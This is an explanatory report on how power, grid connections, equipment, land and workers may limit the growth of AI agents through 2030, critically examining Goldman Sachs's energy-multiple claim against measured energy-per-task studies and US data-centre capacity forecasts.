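# Physical limits on the growth of agentic AI through 2030: power, grid workers, land and equipment

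## What has to be built before an AI agent can run

An AI agent works through a task in many steps. It calls a language model repeatedly, uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and checks its results before continuing, whereas a chatbot gives one reply. Agents run in data centres, which need a site, a lot of electricity, a grid connection, heavy electrical equipment and people to install it. Most of these take longer to supply than software or chips. How much they will slow the spread of agents before 2030 depends on how long each one takes and whether builders can find a way round it.

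### The Goldman Sachs argument

In *Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future*, Seevers, Tofsky and McConathy (2026) argued that investors have focused on chips, while data-centre capacity, power, grid workers, land and slow deliveries of high-voltage components and steel will determine how much agentic AI can grow. The three Goldman Sachs executives wrote the May 2026 paper for Goldman Sachs Alternatives, the part of the bank that invests in infrastructure, private companies and similar assets.

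The reasoning is that an agent uses far more energy on a query than a chatbot does and may run all day instead of only when somebody opens an app. Demand for inference (running a trained model, as opposed to training it) therefore climbs steeply. The supply of power plants, substations and trained workers cannot grow as quickly, so it limits how fast agentic AI can grow. For investors, this implies that profits should move towards the companies that supply whatever is scarce.

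Any of these links could fail independently of the others. To estimate total demand from energy per query, forecasters need to know how many queries people will run and how quickly efficiency will improve. Anyone projecting a shortage for 2028 must also assume that suppliers won't have expanded enough by then.

| What the figure measures | Figure | Where the authors took it from |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per query, agent against chatbot | about 60 to 130 times | a technical paper on the computing cost of agents |
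| Tokens (word fragments) processed, against a chat | about 4 times for one agent, 15 times for several working together | Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models |
| US power shortfall for data centres by 2028 | 45 GW | Goldman Sachs's research division |
| New US power capacity needed for data centres through 2030 | 72 GW | Goldman Sachs's research division |
| Extra power and grid workers needed by 2030 | about 760,000 | a Goldman Sachs article of July 2025 |
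| Share of AI profits going to chips, memory and manufacturing | about 90% | FactSet, a financial data company |

For land and for the waiting times on components and steel, the authors give no figure at all.

*Investing in the Architecture of AI's Future* is marketing. The PDF edition is labeled "financial promotion" at the top, and in the disclosures Goldman Sachs Asset Management states that the material "is not financial research" and that the bank's research division did not produce it. The company adds that it relied on public information without checking it independently. The argument may still be right, but the company raises money for investments in the businesses it calls underpriced, which is a good reason to check the source of each estimate before relying on it.

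Lichtenberg (2026) left out some of that caution in *Goldman sees an AI bottleneck that can't be vibe-coded away*, published the same day as the paper. He presented the energy multiple and the worker count as Goldman's own estimates. He also wrote that Goldman had concluded the labour problem may be harder to solve than the hardware one, although Seevers and colleagues don't rank the shortages.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body with no investment fund to sell, also reported in April 2026 that physical bottlenecks were limiting how fast data centres could expand, but its list of bottlenecks is longer than Goldman's. The IEA's news release, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, includes advanced chips alongside turbines and transformers. The full study, *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, describes high-end memory as a binding constraint on the production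 of AI servers, meaning that easing the memory shortage would raise output when easing other shortages would not. This fits poorly with the view that investors can stop worrying about chips and memory.

### What a data centre contains

Most of an AI data centre's power goes to racks, metal cabinets a little over two metres tall. A standard model from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, and its processors draw more than 100 kilowatts. Racks in non-AI data centres commonly draw about 10 kilowatts, according to *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that follows AI's growth. Fans cannot remove heat that concentrated, so liquid coolant flows through plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large chillers outside the building expel it.

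The electrical side is less well known but makes up much of the work. HDR, an engineering firm, describes the usual layout for a 100-megawatt load. Power arrives at a substation, preferably over two independent lines from the utility. The substation lowers the voltage, and switchgear (the equipment that routes current and cuts it off in a fault) distributes the power to load centres of about 3 megawatts each, with diesel generators sized to match in case the supply fails. At that size, 100 megawatts requires more than thirty load centres, and a gigawatt campus needs ten times as many.

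OpenAI's Stargate Abilene data center campus in Texas occupies an 875-acre site. Epoch AI estimates its cost at $32 billion for construction and computing equipment. About 3,000 people were working there in July 2025, and the developer planned to reach 1.2 gigawatts of capacity two years after breaking ground.

### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and what they leave out

A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is produced or used. It equals 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy. A year has 8,760 hours, so a constant one-gigawatt load uses 8.76 TWh a year.

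The conversion is useful because forecasters use both units. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the world's data-centre consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030. Dividing each by 8.76 gives an average draw of about 55 GW in 2025 and 108 GW in 2030, a rise of about 53 GW. Builders must add more capacity than that because data centres don't run at full power all year. Operators also fill them with servers gradually, and often start with a bigger grid connection than they need.

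A figure in gigawatts may refer to the computing equipment alone, which engineers call the IT load, or to the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. The whole site's power divided by the IT load is the power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The IEA puts PUE at about 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large facilities and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run ones. So 100 megawatts of servers need 120 megawatts from the grid at a PUE of 1.2, and 160 at a PUE of 1.6. Builders largely fix this ratio when they choose the cooling system and the location, and changing it afterwards is expensive.

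A power plant's nameplate capacity is the most it can produce under ideal conditions, and its capacity factor is its average output as a share of that. A solar farm with a nameplate capacity of 100 megawatts and a capacity factor of 25% averages 25 megawatts and produces nothing at night. A gigawatt of new solar panels therefore doesn't offset the demand from a gigawatt of new data centres.

### From bare site to running chips

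A developer starts by securing land, money, water and permits, and signing contracts for power and materials. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* puts the time between a request for services and the start of construction at 12 to 36 months.

Meanwhile, the developer asks the local utility or grid operator for a connection, and engineers study whether the nearby lines and substations can carry the load. In Texas, every site that will draw 75 megawatts or more needs such a study. According to the *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025) from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, the study also determines which new transmission equipment or operating limits the connection requires. ESIG, an association of power-system engineers, lists study times of 3 to 12 months at some American utilities and 6 to 24 months at others, depending largely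 on whether the utility belongs to a regional grid organisation.

If the study shows a shortfall, the utility has to order equipment and build. The IEA estimates that large transformers, which change the voltage between the transmission lines and the site, take two to three years to arrive. New lines also need routes and approvals. According to the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, the whole process from load study to finished line takes four years or more, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022.

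Crews can build the data centre in parallel. They clear the land, put up the shell, and install cooling, switchgear and generators, followed by racks and network cables. Epoch AI, which dates these steps from satellite images and permits, allows 150 days between a building's roof being finished and its first operation. The operator hires and trains staff, tests the connection together with the grid operator, and switches the site on, usually one building at a time. The site counts as energised capacity only once it is built, powered and able to run chips.

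*From Grid to Chip*, a review from Aalborg University in Denmark (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), gives 18 to 36 months for constructing a data centre and 5 to 10 years for the work on the grid. The two proceed in parallel, so the data centre can't open until the slower one is finished. If a building takes 30 months and its power line takes five years, finishing the building in 15 months doesn't make the data centre open any sooner. The review describes finished data centres that could not connect to the grid.

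It seems safer to read the 5 to 10 year range as the wait where the grid is full than as the normal wait. One of the two sources behind it, FTI Consulting's *Current Power Trends and Implications for the Data Center Industry* (2024), applies the range to planning and building new transmission lines, which many sites don't need. The IEA applies it to grid connections in general, but only as an upper bound, saying that waits "can be as long as" that in many jurisdictions. Song and colleagues put the total time from planning to connection at 2 years in Mumbai, 2.5 in Dallas, 5 in Atlanta, 7 in Virginia, and 10 in Amsterdam and Tokyo.

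New power plants also take years to start operating. An insurance executive told Fortune (2026) that developers typically ask for a gigawatt within two years. American power projects that began operating in 2025 took a median of five years from their first request for a grid connection.

Yet the largest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) gives a wider range from the same institute, just over a year to about 3.6 years.

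These figures differ from the grid figures partly because Epoch AI starts counting at the first visible land clearing, which leaves out any years a developer spent waiting for a grid study beforehand. Its sample also includes only projects that reached construction, and many have not. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites an estimate by the data firm Sightline Climate that up to 11 GW of capacity due in 2026 showed no sign of construction that February, even though a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. The rest of the gap arises because builders find ways to start without waiting for a grid connection. The plan at Abilene was to start on gas-fired power generated on site and connect to the grid later.

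### Ceiling, delay and price

Abilene shows that a constraint can change a project without stopping it. The campus was still a plausible two-year project despite a shortage of grid capacity, but the shortage changed where its first electricity came from and what that electricity cost.

In the strictest sense, a constraint is a limit that nobody can exceed in a given period, whatever they pay. The supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to AI chips, comes close to this. The IEA cites analysts who think current production can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027, and a new memory factory takes about two years to bring online. Small countries face a similar limit from their national grids. Epoch AI expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 GW by late 2027. It calculates that 30 GW is about 5% of average US power generation and about 90% of the UK's.

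More often, a constraint delays a project. A transformer may arrive in the third year, or a power line may get its permit after the building is finished. The IEA treats most of the bottlenecks on its list as delays and expects them to start easing after 2030, as factories expand and grid operators reform their connection queues.

The constraint can also be a price. A developer who can't wait for the grid can build a gas plant on site. The IEA estimates that the plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre's demand to run reliably, so the developer pays for machinery that stands idle much of the time. AI companies can afford much of this extra cost, and it is easier to justify when their chips would otherwise have no electricity. A cutting-edge data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt with its computing equipment, which the IEA puts at five to ten times the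 cost of a nuclear plant per kilowatt. A power source that costs as much per kilowatt as a nuclear plant, and has the same capacity as the data centre, would therefore add only a tenth to a fifth to the total cost.

Seevers and colleagues write of bottlenecks that determine "how fast and whether" agentic AI can scale. Evidence that a bottleneck delays growth doesn't establish that it puts a ceiling on growth. But a delay does limit what is available by a given date. If a utility begins planning a transmission line at the end of 2026 and the line takes five years, it carries its first power at the end of 2031. It adds nothing to the power agents can use in 2030, though by 2035 the delay may hardly matter.

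## How the work of agents turns into demand for electricity

Goldman Sachs's case for a shortage starts from a ratio: an agent uses about 60 to 130 times as much energy on a query as a chatbot does. To get from there to gigawatts, forecasters have to multiply several quantities:

power = tasks per day × model calls per task × tokens per call × energy per token × facility overhead ÷ 24 hours

Some of these terms are much more certain than others. An error in facility overhead (power usage effectiveness, or PUE) can't change the result by much. Energy per token can vary more than thirtyfold on the same chips, depending on how the operator runs them. The number of tasks that people will hand to agents in 2030 is a guess. A tenfold error in any one term produces a tenfold error in the estimated gigawatts.

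Energy per token varies so much because of how models process and generate text. A model processes its input in parallel, a step called prefill. It then generates its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's parameters (the numbers learned in training) from memory again. Fetching them for twenty users takes little more energy than fetching them for one, so operators run many requests together, which is called batching. They also store the intermediate results for text the model has already processed, so that it can skip most of that work on the next call. This caching matters a great deal for agents because they resend nearly the same text at every step.

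### Where the 60 to 130 times comes from

The ratio comes from *The Cost of Dynamic Reasoning*, a paper from KAIST, a South Korean research university, first posted in June 2025 and revised in January 2026. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2025) measured the energy used by agents answering questions from HotpotQA, a test whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages. The agents could search Wikipedia and ran on two versions of Meta's open model Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The smaller version used a single A100, a chip Nvidia introduced in 2020, and the larger one used eight.

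The study covers five designs. Chain-of-Thought reasons through a question in a single model call without tools. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using a tool. LLMCompiler plans its tool calls in advance so that some can run at the same time. The energy comparison uses the other two designs, Reflexion and LATS, which use extra computation to get better answers. Reflexion makes an attempt, writes a critique of it and tries again. LATS explores a tree of possible next steps, calling the model separately on different branches. It averaged 71 model calls per request in the study's tests.

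As a baseline, the researchers used ShareGPT, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had the same Llama models give one reply per request.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Time per query | GPU energy per query | Multiple of a single reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, single reply | not scored | 4.2 seconds | 0.32 Wh | 1 |
| 8B, Reflexion | 38% | 649 seconds | 41.53 Wh | 130.9 |
| 8B, LATS | 80% | 381 seconds | 22.76 Wh | 71.7 |
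| 70B, single reply | not scored | 6.4 seconds | 2.55 Wh | 1 |
| 70B, Reflexion | 67% | 720 seconds | 348.41 Wh | 136.5 |
| 70B, LATS | 82% | 306 seconds | 158.48 Wh | 62.1 |

Goldman's multiple of "60 to 130" is roughly the range from 62.1 to 136.5. Reflexion used more energy than a single reply mostly because it ran longer. It kept eight chips occupied for twelve minutes, at an average of about 1.7 kilowatts, to answer one question, while a single reply drew about 1.4 kilowatts for six seconds.

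An agent's design affects its energy use as much as the fact that it is an agent. LATS on the small model got 80% of the questions right with 22.76 Wh, while Reflexion on the large model got 67% right with fifteen times the energy. ReAct, the plainest design that uses tools, averaged 9.6 seconds on HotpotQA when it ran one request at a time on the small model, a little over twice the time of a single chatbot reply. Kim and colleagues don't report ReAct's energy use, but with a running time that short, it can't be close to a hundred times the baseline.

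### From one query to 199 gigawatts

To turn energy per query into power, Kim and colleagues use a short formula:

power = energy per query × queries per day ÷ 24 hours

The estimate for current traffic is based on 71.4 million agent queries a day, which is an estimated 500 million weekly ChatGPT users divided by seven, with one query each. At 348.41 Wh per query, that comes to 24.9 gigawatt-hours a day, or an average of about 1 GW. With LATS, the average is 0.47 GW.

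The scenario for future traffic is 13.7 billion queries a day, the number of searches that Google handles. At that volume, Reflexion would need 4,773 gigawatt-hours a day, or an average of about 199 GW. That is more than 40% of the average load on the US grid, and nearly twice the average draw that the IEA projects for all the world's data centres in 2030. The scenario is strange because every search, even for a phone number or a football score, would become a twelve-minute research process.

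The largest problem with both results is that they leave out batching, the practice of working on many requests at once, which commercial operators rely on. In the same study, batching ReAct requests let a server complete 25 times as many HotpotQA questions per second, and 6.2 times as many tasks on an online-shopping test. Chips draw somewhat more power when they are busier, but far less than 25 times as much, so energy per query must fall sharply.

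Leaving out batching inflates the gigawatt figures far more than the ratio of 60 to 130 times, because chatbots benefit from batching too. At 4.2 seconds per reply, a server handling one ShareGPT request at a time completes about 0.24 requests a second. With batching it completed 6.4, about 27 times as many. Agents may still gain less than chatbots when their contexts are long, because the stored text of each request takes up more chip memory and fewer requests fit at once. LATS also has less to gain than Reflexion because it already runs some of its own calls together.

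The estimate is also higher because Kim and colleagues used the most accurate configuration of each design, and gains in accuracy take much more running time as accuracy nears its maximum. Reflexion gained four percentage points when its running time rose from 16.9 to 25.6 seconds. A later gain of the same size, starting from 56 seconds, took another 269.5 seconds, 31 times as much added time. An operator paying the electricity bill would probably stop earlier. Chips newer than the A100 also do more work per watt, and better models may need fewer attempts.

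Using a single test could bias the result either way. HotpotQA questions are small compared with the software tasks that agents now handle, which makes the estimate too low. But each Wikipedia lookup took 1.2 seconds on average, during which the chip sat idle and still drew power. In ordinary service, other users' requests would fill much of that time, so the estimate could also be too high.

The paper calls its estimate conservative for three reasons. It assumes few users and one query each. It counts only the energy of the GPUs, leaving out other processors, memory, networking, storage and cooling. And commercial models are much larger than 70 billion parameters.

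The point about GPUs is right, and later measurements help estimate its effect. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does the Energy Go?*, found that GPUs used 55% to 59% of their server's energy. If that share holds elsewhere, adding the rest of the server and a PUE of 1.2 roughly doubles the figure. The point about users concerns the number of queries, so it doesn't affect whether 348 Wh is realistic for a single query.

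The argument from model size looks weaker when larger models run in realistic conditions. *Energy Use of AI Inference*, by Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues at Microsoft, estimates the energy use of models with more than 200 billion parameters on H100 chips, the generation after the A100, under realistic workloads and including facility overhead. The median estimate is 0.34 Wh per query, and the middle half of the estimates fall between 0.18 and 0.67 Wh. Kim and colleagues measured 2.55 Wh for a single reply from a model about a third of that size or less, counting only the GPUs. The workloads aren't identical, but batching and newer chips evidently outweigh a large increase in model size.

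Oviedo and colleagues conclude that estimates made outside production conditions can overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. Microsoft sells AI services and so has an interest in low estimates, but the mechanism the paper describes also appears in the KAIST throughput tests.

They also modelled a query with 15 times as many tokens as a typical one and got a median of 4.32 Wh, about 13 times the energy of the typical query. Putting both groups' figures through the KAIST formula shows how much its result depends on energy per query.

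| Type of query | Energy per query | At 71.4 million a day | At 13.7 billion a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion, 70B (Kim and colleagues) | 348.41 Wh | 1.0 GW | 199 GW |
| LATS, 70B (Kim and colleagues) | 158.48 Wh | 0.47 GW | 90.5 GW |
| Single reply, 70B (Kim and colleagues) | 2.55 Wh | 0.008 GW | 1.5 GW |
| Long query (Oviedo and colleagues) | 4.32 Wh | 0.013 GW | 2.5 GW |
| Typical query (Oviedo and colleagues) | 0.34 Wh | 0.001 GW | 0.19 GW |

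A long query isn't necessarily a full agent task, so the 2.5 GW figure isn't a correction of the 199 GW one. But the KAIST result is a poor basis for forecasting power demand, because it describes how much electricity these designs use when each has a server to itself.

### Why token counts give a different ratio

Goldman uses figures of about 4 times as many tokens as a chat for one agent and 15 times for several working together. Both come from one sentence in Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 engineering post about a feature that searches the web with several copies of Claude at once. Anthropic attributes the figures to its own data, but doesn't give a sample size or explain whether they include text the model reread from a cache.

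That omission matters because other token ratios for agents are hundreds of times larger. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. The agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-round chat about code, and about 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem answered in one go.

Nearly all the difference comes from input tokens. At every step, the agent in the experiment sent the model the whole history of the task so far. Suppose each of 50 steps adds 1,000 tokens. The history ends up 50,000 tokens long, but the model receives 1,000 tokens on the first call, 2,000 on the second and so on, for a total of 1.275 million. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total.

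*The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) reports data from GitHub Copilot, a commercial coding assistant. The median request from its coding agent has 68,000 tokens of input and 247 of output, compared with 750 to 1,050 tokens of input and 80 to 105 of output for a median chatbot request. The agent's request therefore has about 65 to 90 times as much input and about 3 times as much output. Around 93% of the agent's input comes from the cache, so the model processes only about 5,000 tokens afresh, some 5 to 7 times as many as for the chatbot.

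These token ratios are all correct for the same request, but none of them measures energy use, because output tokens take the most energy each and cached tokens take the least. Energy use also depends on batching and on how long a chip waits while the agent runs a search or a test. When Oviedo and colleagues scaled up a query under fixed serving conditions, 15 times the tokens took 13 times the energy. The two ratios won't be as close for an agent whose extra tokens mostly come from a cache.

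Anthropic's multiples and the KAIST ones describe different agents, models and baselines, so they also shouldn't be treated as stages of one calculation. Multiplying 15 by 130 would count much of the same extra work twice.

### What working agents used in 2026

Luo and colleagues measured the energy use of a newer agent on newer hardware. They gave 50 SWE-bench tasks to Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, on a server with two of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. The complete server used an average of 2,989 kilojoules, or about 830 Wh, per task. A hard mathematics problem took 87 Wh.

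The agent was again the only workload on the server. GPU power rose to about 800 watts while the model generated text and fell to about 150 watts while the agent ran commands and tests. The server used 63 times as much energy per output token running the agent as it did when handling many chat requests at once.

Most of that factor of 63 appears to come from the lack of batching. In the mathematics test, the model also worked on one problem at a time, but without tools, and used about 32 times as much energy per token as the busy server. The agent's growing context and pauses account for the remaining factor of about 2. At the busy server's rate, the output from an average coding task would take about 13 Wh instead of 830, not counting the extra energy needed for the long context.

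The most detailed record of everyday use comes from *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026), which analyses ten weeks of one engineer's work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, between June and August 2026. The engineer gave it 752 tasks, about 15 per working day. Each task led to about five model calls on average, and each call involved about 267,000 tokens. Of the 992.5 million tokens in total, 94.8% were reread from the cache and less than 0.4% were output.

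The team couldn't measure the energy used by Anthropic's servers, so they modelled it. EcoLogits, an existing calculator, bases its GPU estimate on output tokens and gave about 10 kWh for the ten weeks. The team's own model also counts the energy used to read the cached text each time the agent writes a new token, and gave 248 kWh. Per task, that is about 13 Wh with EcoLogits and 330 Wh with the team's model.

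The higher estimate is close to the 348 Wh that Reflexion used, but for different reasons. About 90% of it comes from reading cached text, and the team had tested their model only on short requests without a cache. They place the result at or towards the high end of the plausible range. EcoLogits ignores the input altogether, which can't be right for requests this long. The true figure is probably between the two estimates, which differ by a factor of 25.

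Based on this record, the engineer's agent would use between 43 and 1,070 kWh over a working year of 220 days. The high estimate is about a tenth of what an average American household uses in a year. Ten million engineers working the same way would need an average of between about 0.05 and 1.2 GW over the year. Even the upper figure is about the demand of one large campus like Stargate Abilene. One engineer isn't a representative sample, though, and agents that run overnight without supervision would use more.

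These tasks average from about 55 to nearly 1,400 times as much energy as a chatbot prompt, for which Google's published median is 0.24 Wh. Goldman's range of 60 to 130 times falls inside that span and is believable for demanding agent tasks, but the evidence can't support a range that narrow.

Agents also waste a good deal of this energy. Bai and colleagues found that the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically used twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and that accuracy stopped improving at a moderate cost. In the expensive runs, agents more often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. Some models used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5 on the same problems. According to Vartziotis and colleagues, starting each task with an empty context would have cut their higher estimate by up to 61%, though the agent would have had to look up some information again.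 They also estimate that Anthropic's large Opus model uses about ten times as much energy as its small Haiku model for the same tokens.

### Why total demand doesn't rise by the same ratio

The energy ratio between an agent task and a chatbot reply doesn't by itself determine how much electricity demand grows, because one task may replace many replies. Suppose a task uses 100 times the energy of one reply. If it replaces twenty replies, it uses five times the energy they would have used. If the person wouldn't have used AI otherwise, all of the task's energy is new demand.

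Electricity demand also depends on the mix of short and long queries. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a service answering a billion queries a day uses 0.8 gigawatt-hours daily, an average of about 33 megawatts. If a tenth of those become long queries, which each take 13 times as much energy, daily consumption more than doubles to 1.8 gigawatt-hours.

Agents are too expensive for some tasks. Anthropic says its multi-agent systems make economic sense only for tasks valuable enough to justify the cost of the extra tokens. OpenAI limited subscribers on its Plus plan to 25 runs of its Deep Research agent every 30 days, which Kim and colleagues cite as a sign of how costly such systems are. Electricity is a small part of the cost. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, even a 330 Wh task uses about three cents' worth.

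Meanwhile, the energy needed for a given task keeps falling. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that individual improvements to models, serving software or hardware cut energy per query by a factor of 1.5 to 3.5, and that combining them could plausibly cut it by a factor of 8 to 20. In their example, such improvements bring daily use by the service where a tenth of queries are long back down to 0.9 gigawatt-hours. For models running on people's own computers, *AgentStop* (2026) cites two- to threefold yearly gains in useful work per watt, though on tasks that don't involve agents. If energy per task halved every year, it would fall sixteenfold over four years, and electricity use would rise only if the number of comparable tasks grew more than sixteenfold.

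Training is becoming more efficient as well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates the gains from better algorithms at about sixfold a year. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that recent growth in capabilities has come mainly from algorithmic progress. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an account of Anthropic's disclosure by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. These figures don't translate directly into energy per agent task. A model that takes less computation to train may also be smaller and take less to run, but developers can also use better algorithms to build a model that works on each problem for longer.

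Kaplan nevertheless considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Developers still need it for experiments, for generating training data and for reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and feedback. They have found other uses for the computing power they save on a single training run.

Agents could use more energy in total even as each task takes less. Economists call this a rebound, and William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when more efficient steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal. Suppose the price and the energy of a task both fall by a factor of *k*, and the number of tasks rises by a factor of *k* to the power *e*, where *e* measures how strongly use responds to price. Total energy is then multiplied by *k* to the power (*e* − 1). If *k* is 10, total energy more than triples when *e* is 1.5 and falls by about two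 thirds when *e* is 0.5.

There are reasons to expect the use of agents to respond strongly to lower costs. A chatbot's use is limited by how much people want to type and read, while an agent can work unattended and start several others. Using more tokens can also produce better results. On a test of finding obscure information online, Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance, so a developer who halves the cost of a token may well use twice as many. The coding results from Bai and colleagues suggest the opposite, because extra tokens often went on repeating the same steps. *e* seems likely to be above 1 for some kinds of work, such as broad searches, but measurements of energy per task can't show whether it is above 1 for agents as a whole.

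This uncertainty also bears on the claim that agents will drive over 90% of future infrastructure demand. An energy ratio alone can't produce such a share. If a fraction *a* of queries goes to agents and each uses *r* times the energy of an ordinary query, agents take this share of the energy used to answer queries:

agents' share = *a* × *r* ÷ (*a* × *r* + 1 − *a*)

Agents would account for 90% of the energy used to answer queries if they handled about 6% of queries at Reflexion's ratio of 136.5, about 13% at LATS's 62.1, or about 41% at the ratio of 13 that Oviedo and colleagues found for long queries. A 90% share is therefore quite conceivable, but Kim and colleagues don't derive it, because their scenarios assume that every query goes to an agent.

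Data centres also use electricity for work other than answering AI queries, such as training models, storing files, streaming video and running ordinary business software. If answering AI queries took half of all data-centre electricity in some future year, agents could account for at most half, even if they handled every query.

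## How much data-centre capacity exists, is being built and is forecast for 2030

Forecasters cannot count the tasks that people will give to agents in 2030, so most start from the number of AI chips sold, the data centres being built or planned, or the power that customers have requested from utilities. Others extend recent growth. Estimates for the US alone range from a few tens of gigawatts to more than 1,000, mostly because forecasters count different things.

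### Counting chips

Chip sales are probably the best guide to what already exists, because most of the manufacturers have to report their revenue to investors. Epoch AI gathers the sales of Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei from financial documents. It multiplies the number of each type of chip by its rated power, roughly the most the chip can draw in sustained use, and multiplies the total by 2.5 to cover the rest of the server, the network, the cooling and the electrical losses. For all chips sold by the end of 2025, this gives:

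12 GW of chips × 2.5 = 30 GW

The 12 GW figure comes from Epoch AI's published 30 GW figure and multiplier. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a similar figure of over 10 GW for the hardware in the same sales database. The full 30 GW is close to New York State's peak demand.

The estimate of total power depends as much on the multiplier as on the chip count. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database multiplies the power of the chips by 1.74 to account for servers and networks, then usually by 1.4 for cooling and losses at peak, which gives 2.44. The second factor is only 1.2 for the most efficient cloud companies. If it were 1.2 everywhere, the multiplier would fall to 2.09 and the world total to about 25 GW.

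Epoch AI assumes that chips come into use about three months after they are sold, and it had to extrapolate some of the sales for the last quarter of 2025. Data centres seldom draw their full capacity. Epoch AI estimates that large AI sites use an average of 60% to 80% of it, so 30 GW of capacity would draw 18 to 24 GW on average. The method leaves out ordinary servers, and sales to date don't show how many chips manufacturers will sell in 2029.

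### Counting projects

To forecast further ahead, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit funded largely by electric utilities, lists the data centres that are operating, under construction and planned in each state, then assumes that developers will finish a certain share of them by 2030. Its *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs*, published in February 2026, sets out three scenarios.

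| Scenario | Under construction | In advanced planning | In early planning | Share of US electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

In energy terms, the range is about 380 to 790 TWh, compared with 177 to 192 TWh in 2024. It covers every kind of data centre, including cryptocurrency mines, so it is much broader than a count of AI chips. The completion shares are assumptions, and they account for most of the difference between 9% and 17%.

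EPRI's new range is about 60% higher than its previous one. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) notes that EPRI forecast in May 2024 that data centres would use at most 9.1% of US electricity in 2030. That maximum is now roughly the Low scenario. EPRI attributes the rise mainly to a surge over the preceding 18 months in projects announced and under construction.

The construction sites are good evidence of future demand, but the announcements are weaker evidence, and the method cannot correct for a change in the share of announced projects that developers finish. If developers announce twice as many early-stage projects and finish the same number as before, that share halves, but the High scenario still counts 30% of the larger total.

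An independent estimate gives EPRI's forecast some support. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, published it in December 2024, starting from shipments of chips and equipment. *Powering Intelligence* describes the two forecasts as roughly consistent through 2028, but both ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

Blanford and colleagues also give the range as 56 to 132 GW of IT capacity, up from 35 to 44 GW in 2024. The energy forecast assumes that data centres will use a larger share of their capacity in 2030. They drew an average of 20 to 22 GW in 2024, about half of their IT capacity. In the 2030 scenarios, they draw an average of 43 to 90 GW, or around 70% to 75%. AI sites may well run closer to full capacity than older data centres do. But if data centres in the High scenario used only the same share of their capacity as in 2024, they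 would consume a little over 600 TWh a year instead of 790.

### Adding up requests to utilities

Developers request power from a utility or grid operator, and adding up these requests gives by far the largest totals. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) puts the US queue for large customers at more than 1,000 GW in June 2026, up from more than 500 GW in December. US power plants have a combined capacity of about 1,300 GW. All three authors write for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data-centre forecasts.

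ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, was assessing more than 410 GW of requests in April 2026, over 87% of it for data centres. The state's record peak demand is about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the requests as "phantom" data-centre demand. The remaining data-centre requests total about 46 GW, more than half of the record peak.

Requests pile up because applying for power is much less of a burden to developers than waiting for it. Latitude Media (2026) reports that developers often announce several projects in parallel to find out which can get permits and power first. If a company wants one 1 GW campus and applies in four places, the queues hold 4 GW of requests. When it chooses a site and withdraws the other three requests, anyone tracking cancellations records a loss of 3 GW, even though the company is still building the full 1 GW it planned.

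Other projects are speculative from the start, with a landowner or new developer hoping to attract a customer later. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026. They report that the developer's website had little more than a contact button and that satellite images showed no physical progress at the site. They also describe a 1.2 GW project at San Marcos in Texas that had only 50 MW due in 2026, although some public estimates counted the full 1.2 GW for that year.

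Developers file fewer requests for grid connections when they have to pay for them. Texas's Senate Bill 6 now requires them to document site control, pay at least $100,000 for a study and accept mandatory power cuts at times. Speculative filings slowed after that. SemiAnalysis treats a project as more than an idea once the developer has secured at least two of land, a power source and permits, and preferably all three.

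Lists of announced projects also overstate what will be built, though less than the queues do. The pipeline of US projects stood at 241 GW at the end of 2025, up 159% in a year, but an analyst told Fortune (2026) that only a third of it (about 80 GW) was under active development and that many of the rest would never go ahead. According to Wood Mackenzie data quoted in CleanTechnica's *Good News* (2026), newly announced capacity halved in the last quarter of 2025.

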